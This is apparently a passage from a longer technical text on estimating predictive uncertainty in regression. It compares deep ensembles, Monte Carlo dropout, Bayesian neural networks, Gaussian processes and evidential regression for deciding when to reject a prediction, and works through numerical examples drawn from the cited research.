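To build a deep ensemble, the designer trains several networks with the same architecture on the same data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the members differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. For regression, each member m usually outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for every input. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one example is

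½ · log(2πσₘ²) + (y − μₘ)² / 2σₘ²

The first term penalizes a large variance everywhere, and the second penalizes a small variance where errors are large. Each member therefore learns to predict a high variance where outcomes vary widely.

The ensemble predicts the average μ̄ of the M means. Its total variance has two parts:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The mean of the ensemble members' variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose three members predict 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, with variances of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. The aleatoric part is 0.05 and the epistemic part is 0.0067. A designer who wants to avoid large errors of any origin can reject predictions whose total variance is high. To reject only those where limited knowledge causes the uncertainty, the designer needs the epistemic part.

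In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) derive several other splits from other loss functions. For the squared error, one version of the epistemic part is twice the variance of the means, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the variance. For the logarithmic score, the corresponding part is the variance of the means divided by σ² if all members predict the same variance σ². The disagreement in the example then scores 0.13 when σ² is 0.05, but 0.013 when σ² is 0.5. A designer who cares about squared error should probably avoid the logarithmic version, because the same disagreement scores lower in a noisier region.

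The main drawback of ensembles is that they multiply the computation and storage of a single network by the number of members. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that five members are common and that adding more brings diminishing returns. Training the members in parallel saves time but not computation.

Ensembles can use fewer computing resources by sharing weights between members, but this tends to make the members' predictions more alike. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one such method, BatchEnsemble, whose members differ only by small changes to a common set of weights. A 2026 study that they cite found that its members compute nearly identical functions. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* uses versions of a model saved during training, so it needs only one training run. These versions show how unstable the predictions are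 near one solution, whereas separately trained networks can reach several solutions.

### Agreement far from the data

The spread of an ensemble's predictions measures only the part of the error that differs between members. If three members predict 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 and the true value is 8, all three are wrong by about 3, but their standard deviation is only 0.08. Those three predictions have the same standard deviation whether the nearest training example is 0.1 or 1,000 away.

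The simplest case is an ensemble of straight lines, each fitted by least squares to the eight points of the running example. The loss has a single minimum, so every random seed leads to the same line. At an input of 7, all members predict −1.57, while the true value is 0.66. The spread of their predictions is zero there and would also be zero at 700.

A neural network's training loss has many minima, so the members of an ensemble differ. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the success of deep ensembles to this variety, and call these ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning. But networks with different weights can compute almost the same function, especially when they share an architecture. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) notes that its epistemic estimates don't include how the predictions would change with a different architecture.

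*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) gives a recent example of members that agree too much, which it calls "epistemic collapse". Graph neural networks make predictions from data arranged as nodes and links. In the regression experiments, the variance of the members' means (the epistemic part) was far smaller than the mean of their variances (the aleatoric part). Earlier work on computer vision had found the epistemic part to be about five times the aleatoric part. Under covariate shift, the members still agreed even though their errors grew, and the ensemble improved the negative log-likelihood by less than 3%.

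Ensembles can also do well outside the training data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) trained models of turbulent flow on one part of the input space and tested them on the rest. The largest errors did not occur at the point farthest from the training data. Most methods' uncertainty varied only with distance, but the ensemble's followed the pattern of errors more closely. The ensemble was still overconfident at the border of the training data, where a selector has to start rejecting. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that replace slow engineering simulations of cars and aircraft wings, and treats their response to unfamiliar inputs as something to test for each application.

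A designer can also make the ensemble members disagree on purpose. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) give each member its own random function, which stays fixed, and train a second network so that the sum of the two fits the data. The members' sums agree at the training inputs, but the random functions can make them differ elsewhere.

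An ensemble of linear models with two inputs might be trained on examples in which the second input is always zero. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets that input's weight to zero in every member, so the members agree however large the input becomes. With random functions, each member keeps its own random weight for the second input, because that weight doesn't affect predictions on the training data. The members then disagree about any query whose second input is not zero. Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure gives exact Bayesian results for linear models with Gaussian noise if each member also fits a slightly noisy copy of the labels, but they have no such proof for neural networks.

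### The variance of Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step it switches off each unit with probability p, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any single unit. Dropout is normally off during prediction, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the input through the network S times, and uses the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty score. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) gave the method a theoretical basis by showing that training with dropout before every layer of weights is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process.

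The variance is easy to calculate for one linear unit with inputs xⱼ and weights wⱼ. Its output on a single pass is

f(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼzⱼ / (1 − p)

where zⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average output at Σ wⱼxⱼ. The variance of zⱼ is p(1 − p), so the variance of zⱼ/(1 − p) is p/(1 − p). The unit drops each input independently, so the variances add up:

Var f(x) = p/(1 − p) · Σ wⱼ²xⱼ²

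For one input with w = 2, x = 3 and p = 0.1, the average output is 6. The variance is 0.1/0.9 · 4 · 9 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2.

This formula does not include the number of training examples or their location. The standard deviation is 0 at x = 0, 2 at x = 3 and 4 at x = 6. If all the training examples lie near 3, the score is lower at 0, where there are no data, than at the training inputs.

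The data do affect the weights, but not in a way that registers how many examples there are. Suppose the only training example is x = 3 with the label 6.67. The squared error, averaged over all the ways of dropping the input, is

(y − wx)² + p/(1 − p) · w²x²

This is smallest at w = (1 − p) · y/x = 2. A million copies of the example give the same average loss, so the weight and the standard deviation both stay at 2. By contrast, the standard error of an average falls by a factor of 1,000 when the number of independent measurements rises from one to a million.

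### Osband's criticism and the replies

Osband criticised dropout on these grounds in 2016. In the 2018 paper, Osband and colleagues state the point as a lemma. For any network and any loss, duplicating the whole dataset at a fixed dropout rate leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but conclude that a system using dropout cannot distinguish data seen once from data seen many times.

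*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) shows a related problem with dropout. Its test network was trained on 20 noisy examples with inputs between 0 and 1, but none between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.75, the average dropout prediction was far outside the range of the labels. Where there were data, the estimated uncertainty fell almost to zero. The paper suggests that dropout only makes local changes to a single fitted network. It uses the bootstrap instead, which trains each member of an ensemble on a different random sample of the examples.

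Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that the dropout rate should fall as data accumulate. At a fixed rate, a network can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, and very small weights would prevent it from fitting the data. Their method learns a rate for each layer along with the weights. The training objective includes a term that pushes the rates towards 0.5, but this term is divided by the number of examples, so it has less effect as the dataset grows. Turning units fully on or off provides no gradient for learning the rates, so they use a smooth approximation instead.

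They tested the method on data from a straight line plus noise. With ten training examples, the learned rates were near 0.5. With 10,000, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty was lower. Osband and colleagues accept that tuning improves the approximation but point out that there is no guarantee of how fast it converges or how close it is to exact inference.

A tuned dropout rate depends on the amount of data but not on where the data lies, because each layer has one rate for all inputs. In the linear unit, cutting p from 0.1 to 0.01 with the weight unchanged lowers the standard deviation at x = 3 from 2 to 0.60, and by the same factor at every other input, including those without training data nearby. A selector that rejects the 10% of inputs with the highest standard deviations would therefore reject the same ones as before.

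How the learned dropout rates respond to the amount of data also depends on the implementation. Tangsali and colleagues give the term that pushes these rates towards 0.5 a fixed weight of 0.0001, which they do not divide by the number of examples. Duplicating the dataset leaves their training objective unchanged, so the learned rates would not fall unless somebody lowered that weight.

*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) replies to Osband in a different way. It treats the random switching as part of the prior, the assumptions made before seeing any data. A prior need not change as data arrive, so a constant dropout rate is not a flaw. This is a reasonable defence of dropout as a training method, but a weaker defence of the rejection score, because variance across passes then partly reflects an assumption that the data never updated. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) also interprets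 dropout as a change to the original Bayesian model, and notes that the dropout probability, which controls the result, is arbitrary.

Dropping inputs causes another problem. If a network has only one input, dropping it produces the same output for every query. Two queries with very different average predictions therefore cannot both have a small variance, however deep the network is. When Gal and colleagues let the dropout rates adapt on standard regression datasets, the rate for the input layer always fell to almost zero.

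### Bayesian neural networks and their approximations

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over the weights. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data to give the posterior distribution, which favours weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. The prediction averages over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Where the data do not determine the function, many different functions can keep substantial probability, and their predictions differ.

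Calculating the exact posterior over the weights is infeasible for all but the simplest networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the true posterior, but it takes too long for most practical networks. Mean-field variational inference is faster. It gives each weight an independent normal distribution and adjusts the means and variances to bring the combined distribution as close as possible to the posterior. This doubles the number of trainable parameters. At prediction time, the system draws several sets of weights and uses the variance of their outputs as the uncertainty score.

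The Laplace approximation can add uncertainty to an already trained network. It places a normal distribution around the trained weights, whose width depends on how sharply the loss rises around them. Designers often apply it only to the last layer to save computation. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this ignores uncertainty about the features from earlier layers, so it has the same limitation as a distance in feature space.

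### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

In the running example, the query at 3 lies in a gap between training inputs at 2 and 4. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that some approximate Bayesian neural networks cannot give high uncertainty in such a gap if they give low uncertainty at the data on both sides. The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

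In a mean-field network, if a query lies between two inputs on opposite sides of zero and is closer to zero than either, the variance at the query is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. Designers usually subtract the average training input before training. In the running example, the average is 2.31, so the query at 3 moves to 0.69 and the training inputs at 0 and 4 move to −2.31 and 1.69. The bound therefore applies, and if the standard deviation is 0.1 at both training inputs, it can be at most 0.14 at the query.

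Dropout has a stricter limit if it does not drop the inputs. The variance anywhere between two points is at most the larger of the variances at those points. If the standard deviation is at most 0.1 at the training inputs 2 and 4, it is also at most 0.1 at 3. A better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove either limit. The limits do not apply at 7, which is outside the data, so a selector may reject that query and still accept the one at 3.

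The dropout limit follows from the variance of a linear unit. With fixed weights in the first layer, each hidden unit outputs a value hⱼ(x), and the variance of the network's output is

Var f(x) = p/(1 − p) · Σ wⱼ²hⱼ(x)²

Each hⱼ is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, or the reverse. Its square is therefore convex, and so is a sum of such squares, which means the sum cannot have a bump in the middle. The mean-field case is harder to prove because the first-layer weights vary too. Both arguments rely on independent random changes to the output weights. Correlated changes could partly cancel at the data but not in the gap, which would allow the bump.

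Foong and colleagues then checked whether the true posterior has this problem. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave clearly higher uncertainty between the clusters than at the data, and so did exact inference for an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process. The mean-field and dropout networks were as confident between the clusters as at the data. The fault therefore comes from the approximation, because the same model is uncertain between the clusters when the inference is accurate.

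### Deeper networks and wrong models

Foong and colleagues prove that these limits disappear with two or more hidden layers. Such a network, with either approximation, can match any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired. However, training may not find the right weights. In their experiments with deeper networks, the standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small. When they started some networks from weights that already gave high uncertainty in the gap, further training removed it, which suggests that the training objective is part of the cause.

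*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. Its three-layer mean-field network had clearly higher uncertainty between clusters, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives. Unlike Foong and colleagues' work, the experiment adjusted the balance between the prior and the data, and it used priors of a different scale. A deep network can therefore give good uncertainty estimates, but a designer can't assume that it will.

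Foong and colleagues showed the practical effect in an experiment on ship engine data. They started with five labelled examples and repeatedly added the example with the highest predicted variance, until they had added 50. They compared this with adding examples at random. The table gives the root mean squared test error, on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 1.

| Method | One hidden layer, random | One hidden layer, highest variance | Three hidden layers, random | Three hidden layers, highest variance |
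|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Mean-field | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Dropout | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Exact inference reduced the error to about a third or less. With one hidden layer, choosing training examples by mean-field or dropout variance was far worse than choosing them at random. Choosing by mean-field variance missed many of the clusters entirely, including all of those closest to the centre of the data. A selector based on the same variance would tend to accept queries from those clusters, even though the network had never trained on examples from them.

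Exact Bayesian inference can still fail if the model is wrong. Suppose the model for the eight-point example is a straight line with known noise and a very broad prior. The exact posterior variance of the line is then the noise variance times the leverage, which is 0.17 at 1.2, 0.14 at 3 and 0.97 at 7. The query at 3 therefore ranks as the safest of the three, even though it lies in the gap. This ranking would be right if the relation were known to be a straight line, but here the relation is a sine.

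The prior over a neural network's weights has similar consequences, but they are harder to foresee. Foong and colleagues describe a common prior that assigns every weight a standard deviation of 1. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, the output at the origin then has a standard deviation of about 1,000, even if the designer has scaled the labels to a standard deviation of 1. Foong and colleagues mention that a bad prior and a bad approximation might together produce useful error bars, but such error bars would be little guide to the exact Bayesian answer. A designer who sees a low score in a gap needs to ask whether a more accurate calculation would raise it. If it would not, the designer has to change the model or the prior.

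### What these methods detect that a support score does not

Two regions can contain the same number of training examples but differ greatly in noise. A neighbour count can be the same in both even if outcomes have a variance of 0.04 in one and 4 in the other. The average variance predicted by an ensemble can reveal this difference if each region has enough data to learn from. A designer could add the spread of the neighbours' labels to a support score, but that spread also grows where the function is steep.

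Predicted variance can reflect a model's errors as well as noise in the data. Tangsali and colleagues use computer simulations that always give the same result for the same input and settings. Their Gaussian process model still learns a residual variance, because the network does not reproduce every detail of the simulated result. They call this variance model discrepancy, since more data or a better network might reduce it. The distinction matters a great deal when deciding whether to collect more data, but little when deciding whether to reject a prediction, because a large expected error is a reason to reject it whatever the cause.

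Disagreement between ensemble members can also reveal difficult inputs in regions that the training data covers well. One dataset used by Tangsali and colleagues contains 150 simulated car crashes in which the thickness of 33 components varies by up to 20%. The test designs come from the same range as the training designs, and the hardest ones to predict are not necessarily far from the rest. A slight change in thickness might cause a part to buckle differently. Members that place this change in buckling at different thicknesses will disagree near it, even though a distance threshold would accept all of these designs.

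Model disagreement also depends on which variables matter for the prediction. Osband and colleagues criticise scores based on how often similar inputs have occurred, because inputs that are similar overall need not be similar for the task, and vice versa. An unusual value of an irrelevant variable can lower a support score, but it will not increase disagreement in an ensemble that has learned to ignore that variable. Ignoring the variable avoids needless rejections, but it is risky if the variable was irrelevant only within the range of the training data.

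Many engineering models predict thousands of values at once, such as the pressure at every point on a car's surface, but the engineer wants one number computed from them, such as drag. An ensemble can compute the drag from each member's complete prediction and use the variance of these results as the score, which accounts for correlations between errors at different points. If the drag is a sum over 100 points with equal standard deviations and identical errors, treating the errors as independent makes the standard deviation of the sum ten times too small.

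Finally, these methods do not need the training data after training. Tangsali and colleagues trained their car model on 3,252 vehicle shapes, each with a detailed surface mesh, but the ensemble keeps only five networks and dropout keeps one, regardless of the number of shapes. This also helps when the data are confidential, whereas a knowledge base of patient records keeps the records themselves. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* shows that its method, which uses versions of the model saved during training, works with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model reveals about any single training record.

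The designer still needs some labelled examples to set the scale of the score. The dropout and ensemble versions tested by Tangsali and colleagues measure only disagreement, which leaves out the error that the members share. To correct the scale, they multiply each predicted standard deviation by

s = √((1/n) Σ eᵢ²/σᵢ²)

where eᵢ is the prediction error and σᵢ the predicted standard deviation for each of n calibration values. If errors are typically three times the predicted standard deviation, s is 3. They use one factor for each output, so the correction does not change the ranking of inputs by that output's score. If the members agree on a wrong prediction at 7, multiplying their small spread by 3 still leaves it ranked as safer than a correct prediction on which they disagree slightly more.

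## Gaussian processes, evidential regression and other overlaps between the two approaches

Some models compute uncertainty from the positions of the training inputs, so their uncertainty estimate also serves as a support score. The clearest case is the Gaussian process, discussed earlier as the infinitely wide network whose uncertainty was high between clusters of data.

### The variance of a Gaussian process

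A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, and usually falls as the inputs move apart. After n training examples with noise variance σ², the variance of the function at a query x is

v(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_x

where k_x lists the kernel values between the query and each training input, K holds the kernel values between the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the variance before seeing any data, and the second is the reduction that the data bring. The labels do not appear. If the kernel and the noise level are fixed, a designer could calculate v(x) before measuring a single outcome.

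Take one training example, the kernel exp(−d²/2) for two inputs at distance d, and a noise variance of 0.01. The formula becomes 1 − exp(−d²)/1.01. The variance is about 0.05 at distance 0.2, 0.64 at distance 1 and 1.0 at distance 3, where the example no longer has any noticeable effect. With the same kernel and noise variance, the eight points of the running example give:

| Query | Variance v(x) | Prediction | Actual error |
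|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.006 | 0.94 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | below 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.75 |

v(x) ranks the queries in the same order as the neighbour count or the kernel mass. Like those scores, it measures input support and does not depend on whether the labels make the query easy. If the labels at 4, 4.5 and 5 had all been 0.91, v(3) would still be 0.12, but the error bound from the Lipschitz envelope would rise from 0.27 to 1.10.

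The Gaussian process and the kernel mass treat redundant examples differently. A million copies of one example at distance 1 have a million times the kernel mass of a single copy, but they only lower v(x) from 0.64 to 0.63. The copies remove the noise at their own location but add no information about how the function changes between there and the query. This makes v(x) a better measure of support in cases like the repeated X-rays of one child.

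Without noise, the square root of v(x) equals P(x), the factor in the kernel-based error bound B · P(x). The two approaches therefore use the same quantity, one as a standard deviation and the other as part of a worst-case bound. Using it in the bound requires a limit B on the norm of the true function, while using it as a standard deviation assumes that the function is a typical draw from the Gaussian process.

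The main practical obstacle is the size of K, which has a row and a column for every training example. With 100,000 examples, K has ten billion entries, and the computation needed to invert it exactly grows with the cube of the number of examples.

### What the kernel assumes

The kernel determines how far an example's influence reaches. It measures distance in units of the length scale, which is 1 in the table above. Halving the length scale to 0.5 raises v(3) from 0.12 to about 0.94, because the function can now change and change back within the gap. Choosing the length scale is therefore much like choosing a radius for the two-neighbour rule, and it cannot be done from the training inputs alone.

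Designers usually fit the length scale and the noise level to the labels, so the labels influence v(x) indirectly. This can help when each variable has its own length scale, because a variable that doesn't affect the outcome gets a long one, and unusual values of it then barely raise the variance. However, the fit only reflects how the function behaves where there are data. If the true function has a spike of height 10 between 2 and 4, the eight labels don't change, so v(3) stays at 0.12 and the prediction is wrong by nearly 30 standard deviations.

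The kernel in the example also implies that the function is very smooth and varies about equally fast everywhere. If the function is flat in one region and steep in another, no single length scale suits both. A fitted length scale is a compromise, so v(x) may be too small in the steep region. The Lipschitz constant had the same difficulty with a single steep stretch, but setting it too high only causes needless rejections.

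### Distance-aware neural networks

Distance-aware neural networks apply a Gaussian process in feature space by using it in place of the network's last layer. The Gaussian process is usually an approximate one that describes each input by a fixed number m of features. Its variance has the form φᵀΣφ, a version of leverage, where φ holds the query's features and Σ is an m-by-m matrix that summarises the features of all the training examples. Each prediction takes one pass through the network and no search through stored data.

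As with any distance in feature space, an unfamiliar input can still get a familiar representation, because ordinary training rewards the network for discarding every difference that doesn't matter for the training labels. One remedy uses residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, two inputs at distance d come out of the block at a distance between

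(1 − c) · d and (1 + c) · d

so they can't collapse onto each other. With ten blocks and c = 0.1, the final distance is between 0.35 and 2.6 times the original. To keep c small, the designer limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, a technique called spectral normalisation. SNGP, short for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, combines this with an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer.

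A network that preserves distances between inputs also preserves differences that are irrelevant to the outcome, such as the brightness of an X-ray. The lower limit on distances does not hold for layers that reduce the number of dimensions, and it approaches zero as c approaches 1. Even with c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink the distance between two inputs to about a thousandth of its original value.

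### Deep evidential regression

Other networks produce a number called "evidence" without measuring distance to any data. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, train a network to output four numbers for each input: γ, ν, α and β. These describe a distribution over the possible means μ and variances σ² of the outcome:

μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν), σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

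From this distribution follow a prediction and two uncertainties:

- prediction: γ
- aleatoric variance: β / (α − 1)
- epistemic variance: β / (ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the variance of an average of ν measurements is the variance of one measurement divided by ν. In Bayesian statistics, ν can therefore be interpreted as the number of "virtual observations" behind the estimated mean. Amini and colleagues define the total evidence as 2ν + α.

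In a Gaussian process or a neighbour count, a fixed rule determines how adding a training example near the query changes the score. In evidential regression, the network computes ν from the input with its weights, like any other output, without counting training examples. If it outputs ν = 100 in a region with no training data, no term of the training loss penalizes this, because the loss only includes training inputs.

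For a training example with label y, the loss is

−log p(y | γ, ν, α, β) + λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α)

The first term rewards a good fit. The second, weighted by λ, penalises evidence in proportion to the prediction error. The method needs only one pass through one network. On nine standard datasets, a prediction took about 1 millisecond, compared with 3 to 4 milliseconds for dropout with five passes or an ensemble of five networks. In a test on y = x³ plus noise, with training inputs between −4 and 4, the epistemic uncertainty grew outside that range, as it should.

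### One fit, many amounts of evidence

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, show that the loss doesn't determine the four numbers. Averaging over μ and σ² gives a Student t-distribution for the outcome, with centre γ, 2α degrees of freedom and squared width

β(1 + ν) / (να)

Different pairs of ν and β give the same width, and so exactly the same fit to any label. For α = 2 and a width of 1:

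| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

The total variance is 2 in every row, so the data can determine the total but not how it is split. The penalty doesn't resolve this, because it is smaller for smaller ν, so the optimiser can lower the loss by moving down the table, whatever the labels are.

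Yet the method often gives sensible results, which Meinert and colleagues attribute to how training proceeds. They trained 50 networks on 1,000 examples of the same cubic. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν fell fastest where the network was slow to fit the curve, and its final value depended largely on the errors in the first rounds of training. The epistemic uncertainty therefore reflects how quickly the network learned at each point, which can correlate with the amount of data there but doesn't measure it. α stayed near 2 across the training range, although it should have been large there if it counted observations. The estimated aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, but the true value was 3.

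Noise can also inflate the epistemic uncertainty estimate, because noisy labels cause large errors no matter how many there are. Meinert and colleagues demonstrated this with data whose noise variance was 100 times higher on one side of a narrow peak than on the other. A designer using the estimate to decide where to collect more data would choose the noisy side. They reduced the effect by dividing each error by the width of the t-distribution before applying the penalty.

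In a test on depth estimation, which predicts the distance of every pixel in a photograph, they rejected the pixels with the highest uncertainty and measured the error of the rest. The original epistemic score did well, but it was almost the same as the width of the t-distribution, which mainly reflects noise. The score 1/√ν, which removes that width, was less useful. They then trained an ordinary network that outputs a mean and a variance. With longer training, its standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Much of the benefit may therefore not require an evidential distribution.

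### Later criticism and replies

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extend the argument to classification and counts. They compare the learned distribution with a reference distribution that describes how the fitted model would vary over repeated draws of the training data. They find that the evidential methods don't reproduce this reference distribution. They also point out that most of the tasks used to support these methods, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, need only a measure that ranks inputs.

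Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the epistemic uncertainty learned by evidential methods doesn't vanish even with infinite data. They think these methods are better described as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and succeed on practical tasks despite their poor uncertainty estimates. A selector that applies a fixed threshold to this uncertainty could therefore keep rejecting some inputs however much data the designer collects about them. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel doesn't have this problem, because v(x) falls towards zero wherever examples accumulate.

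Defenders of evidential learning mostly accept the theoretical criticism of it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to clicks on search results, acknowledges that its training objective does not give the epistemic distribution the right shape. It treats the method as a useful heuristic and relies on early stopping and a term that rewards spread-out distributions. Early stopping fits the finding of Meinert and colleagues because it preserves differences in how far training has progressed. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), an overview of uncertainty methods, still lists evidential learning but cautions that its epistemic part does not always behave like a posterior variance.

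*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) finds that a network learns poorly from examples in regions where its confidence is low, and adds a term to the loss to correct this. The term helps the network fit those examples, but it does not make ν a count of them.

The more recent repairs are for classification, where the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, describe two variants from 2025, one that makes the strength of the prior adjustable and one that uses a more flexible distribution. In their view neither stops the evidence for the correct class from growing without limit, so that even random noise can receive a large amount. They derive a new loss from approximate Bayesian inference, which penalises evidence for every class, and they add a layer that computes the evidence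 for class k as

softplus(s · (cos(z, rₖ) − m))

where z is the representation of the input, rₖ is a learned prototype of the class, s and m are learned numbers, and softplus is a smooth function that keeps the result positive. A cosine is at most 1, so the evidence has a ceiling. But a cosine only compares directions. A representation 1,000 times as long as the prototype and pointing the same way gets the maximum, so this layer limits overconfidence without measuring distance. Tang and colleagues report better detection of unfamiliar images than earlier evidential classifiers. Their loss doesn't carry over to regression as it stands, and the ambiguity between ν and β remains.

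Meinert and colleagues argue that the heuristic is still useful for rejecting predictions. If a high score only means that a person takes over, its exact value matters little. This defence is fair for inputs that resemble the calibration cases, but in a region with no data, the ranking of inputs by score is itself an extrapolation.

### Prototypes as pieces of evidence

"Evidence" has an older meaning in Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents how far evidence supports a claim and can distinguish complete ignorance from conflicting evidence. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* describes deep evidential regression, the method of Amini and colleagues, as incorporating this theory. Denœux states in *Quantifying Prediction Uncertainty in Regression using Random Fuzzy Sets* that the two are unrelated. He seems right, since the method has no separate pieces of evidence and no rule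 for combining them.

His own model, ENNreg, has both. It summarises the training data with K prototypes, which are points in the input space. Prototype pₖ has a similarity to the input that falls with distance:

sₖ(x) = exp(−aₖ² · ‖x − pₖ‖²)

Each prototype offers a local prediction μₖ(x), which is a linear function of the input, along with a variance and a precision sₖ(x) · τₖ. A precision of zero means that the prototype offers no information. A generalised form of Dempster's rule, the theory's rule for combining independent pieces of evidence, adds the precisions:

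τ(x) = Σ sₖ(x) · τₖ

The final prediction is the average of the local predictions, weighted by their precisions. The model also outputs a variance for aleatoric uncertainty, while τ(x) represents epistemic uncertainty. τ(x) goes to zero far from all prototypes, whatever the weights are.

The running example has two clusters, so K = 2. Denœux starts with prototypes at the cluster centres (here 1 and 4.5), sets τₖ to 1 and derives aₖ from the spread of each cluster. Before training, τ(x) is 0.96 at 1.2, 0.02 at 3 and about 0.000000007 at 7. Here τ(x) is a kernel mass computed from two prototypes instead of eight examples. The starting predictions are crude (0.65 at 1.2). Training then adjusts the prototypes, local predictions and precisions together.

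Because of this training, τ(x) is not purely a support score. In one of Denœux's experiments, 300 training inputs were spread evenly between −2 and 2, with noise that increased from left to right. The precision rose at first and then fell as the errors grew, even though the density of the data was constant. Training can also move a prototype away from the data it started from. The combination rule treats the prototypes as independent, so two prototypes in the same place count double, whereas a Gaussian process would discount the second.

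The scale of τ(x) depends on a setting of the loss that trades caution against precision. The best precision ranges from zero at one extreme of this setting to infinity at the other, so Denœux checks the result on held-out data. For each input he forms an interval to which the model assigns a given degree of belief, say 90%, and requires that at least 90% of these intervals contain the outcome. If they don't, he multiplies every precision by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of the inputs. On two datasets the intervals were too cautious and he doubled the precisions, while on a dataset about concrete he cut them to a tenth. His experiments test accuracy and intervals on random splits of each dataset, but don't test how well τ(x) works for rejection.

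### Rejecting when the expected regret is too high

A threshold on any of these scores needs to be justified in terms of error. Franc and Paplham do this with their epistemic reject-option predictor, mentioned earlier, which rejects only where the training data are insufficient. They penalize each prediction by its regret relative to an ideal predictor that knows the true parameters θ of the relation, and each rejection by a fixed amount δ. They prove that the expected penalty is lowest when the predictor makes the ordinary Bayesian prediction if that prediction's expected regret, given the training data, is at most δ, and rejects otherwise.

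Under squared loss this becomes a threshold on a variance. Write m_θ(x) for the mean outcome at x if the parameters are θ. As before, the expected regret of a prediction ŷ for a given θ is

(ŷ − m_θ(x))²

The designer doesn't know θ, so they average (ŷ − m_θ(x))² over the posterior. This average is smallest when ŷ is the posterior mean of m_θ(x), where it equals the posterior variance of m_θ(x). So the rule accepts x if this epistemic variance is at most δ. Many Bayesian neural networks already output this variance, and an ensemble approximates it with the variance of its members' means. The theorem gives a reason to use this variance for rejection, provided that the ensemble's members resemble draws from the posterior.

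If the prior over functions is a Gaussian process, the epistemic variance is v(x). This variance depends only on the kernel, the noise level and the positions of the training inputs, so the rule tests both support and uncertainty. Unlike a neighbour count, the kernel converts distance into expected squared error. With δ = 0.5 and a length scale of 1, the rule accepts the queries at 1.2 and 3 and rejects the one at 7. With a length scale of 0.5, it also rejects the query at 3.

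The straight-line model of Franc and Paplham works the same way. Its epistemic variance is

xᵀ(XᵀN⁻¹X + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹x

where x contains the input and a constant 1, X holds the training inputs in the same form, N is a diagonal matrix of the known noise variances, and Λ holds the prior variances of the slope and the intercept. This is leverage again, with noisy examples counting for less and the prior acting like a few extra observations. As data accumulate in every direction, the first term in the bracket grows while Λ⁻¹ stays the same, so the prior matters less and less.

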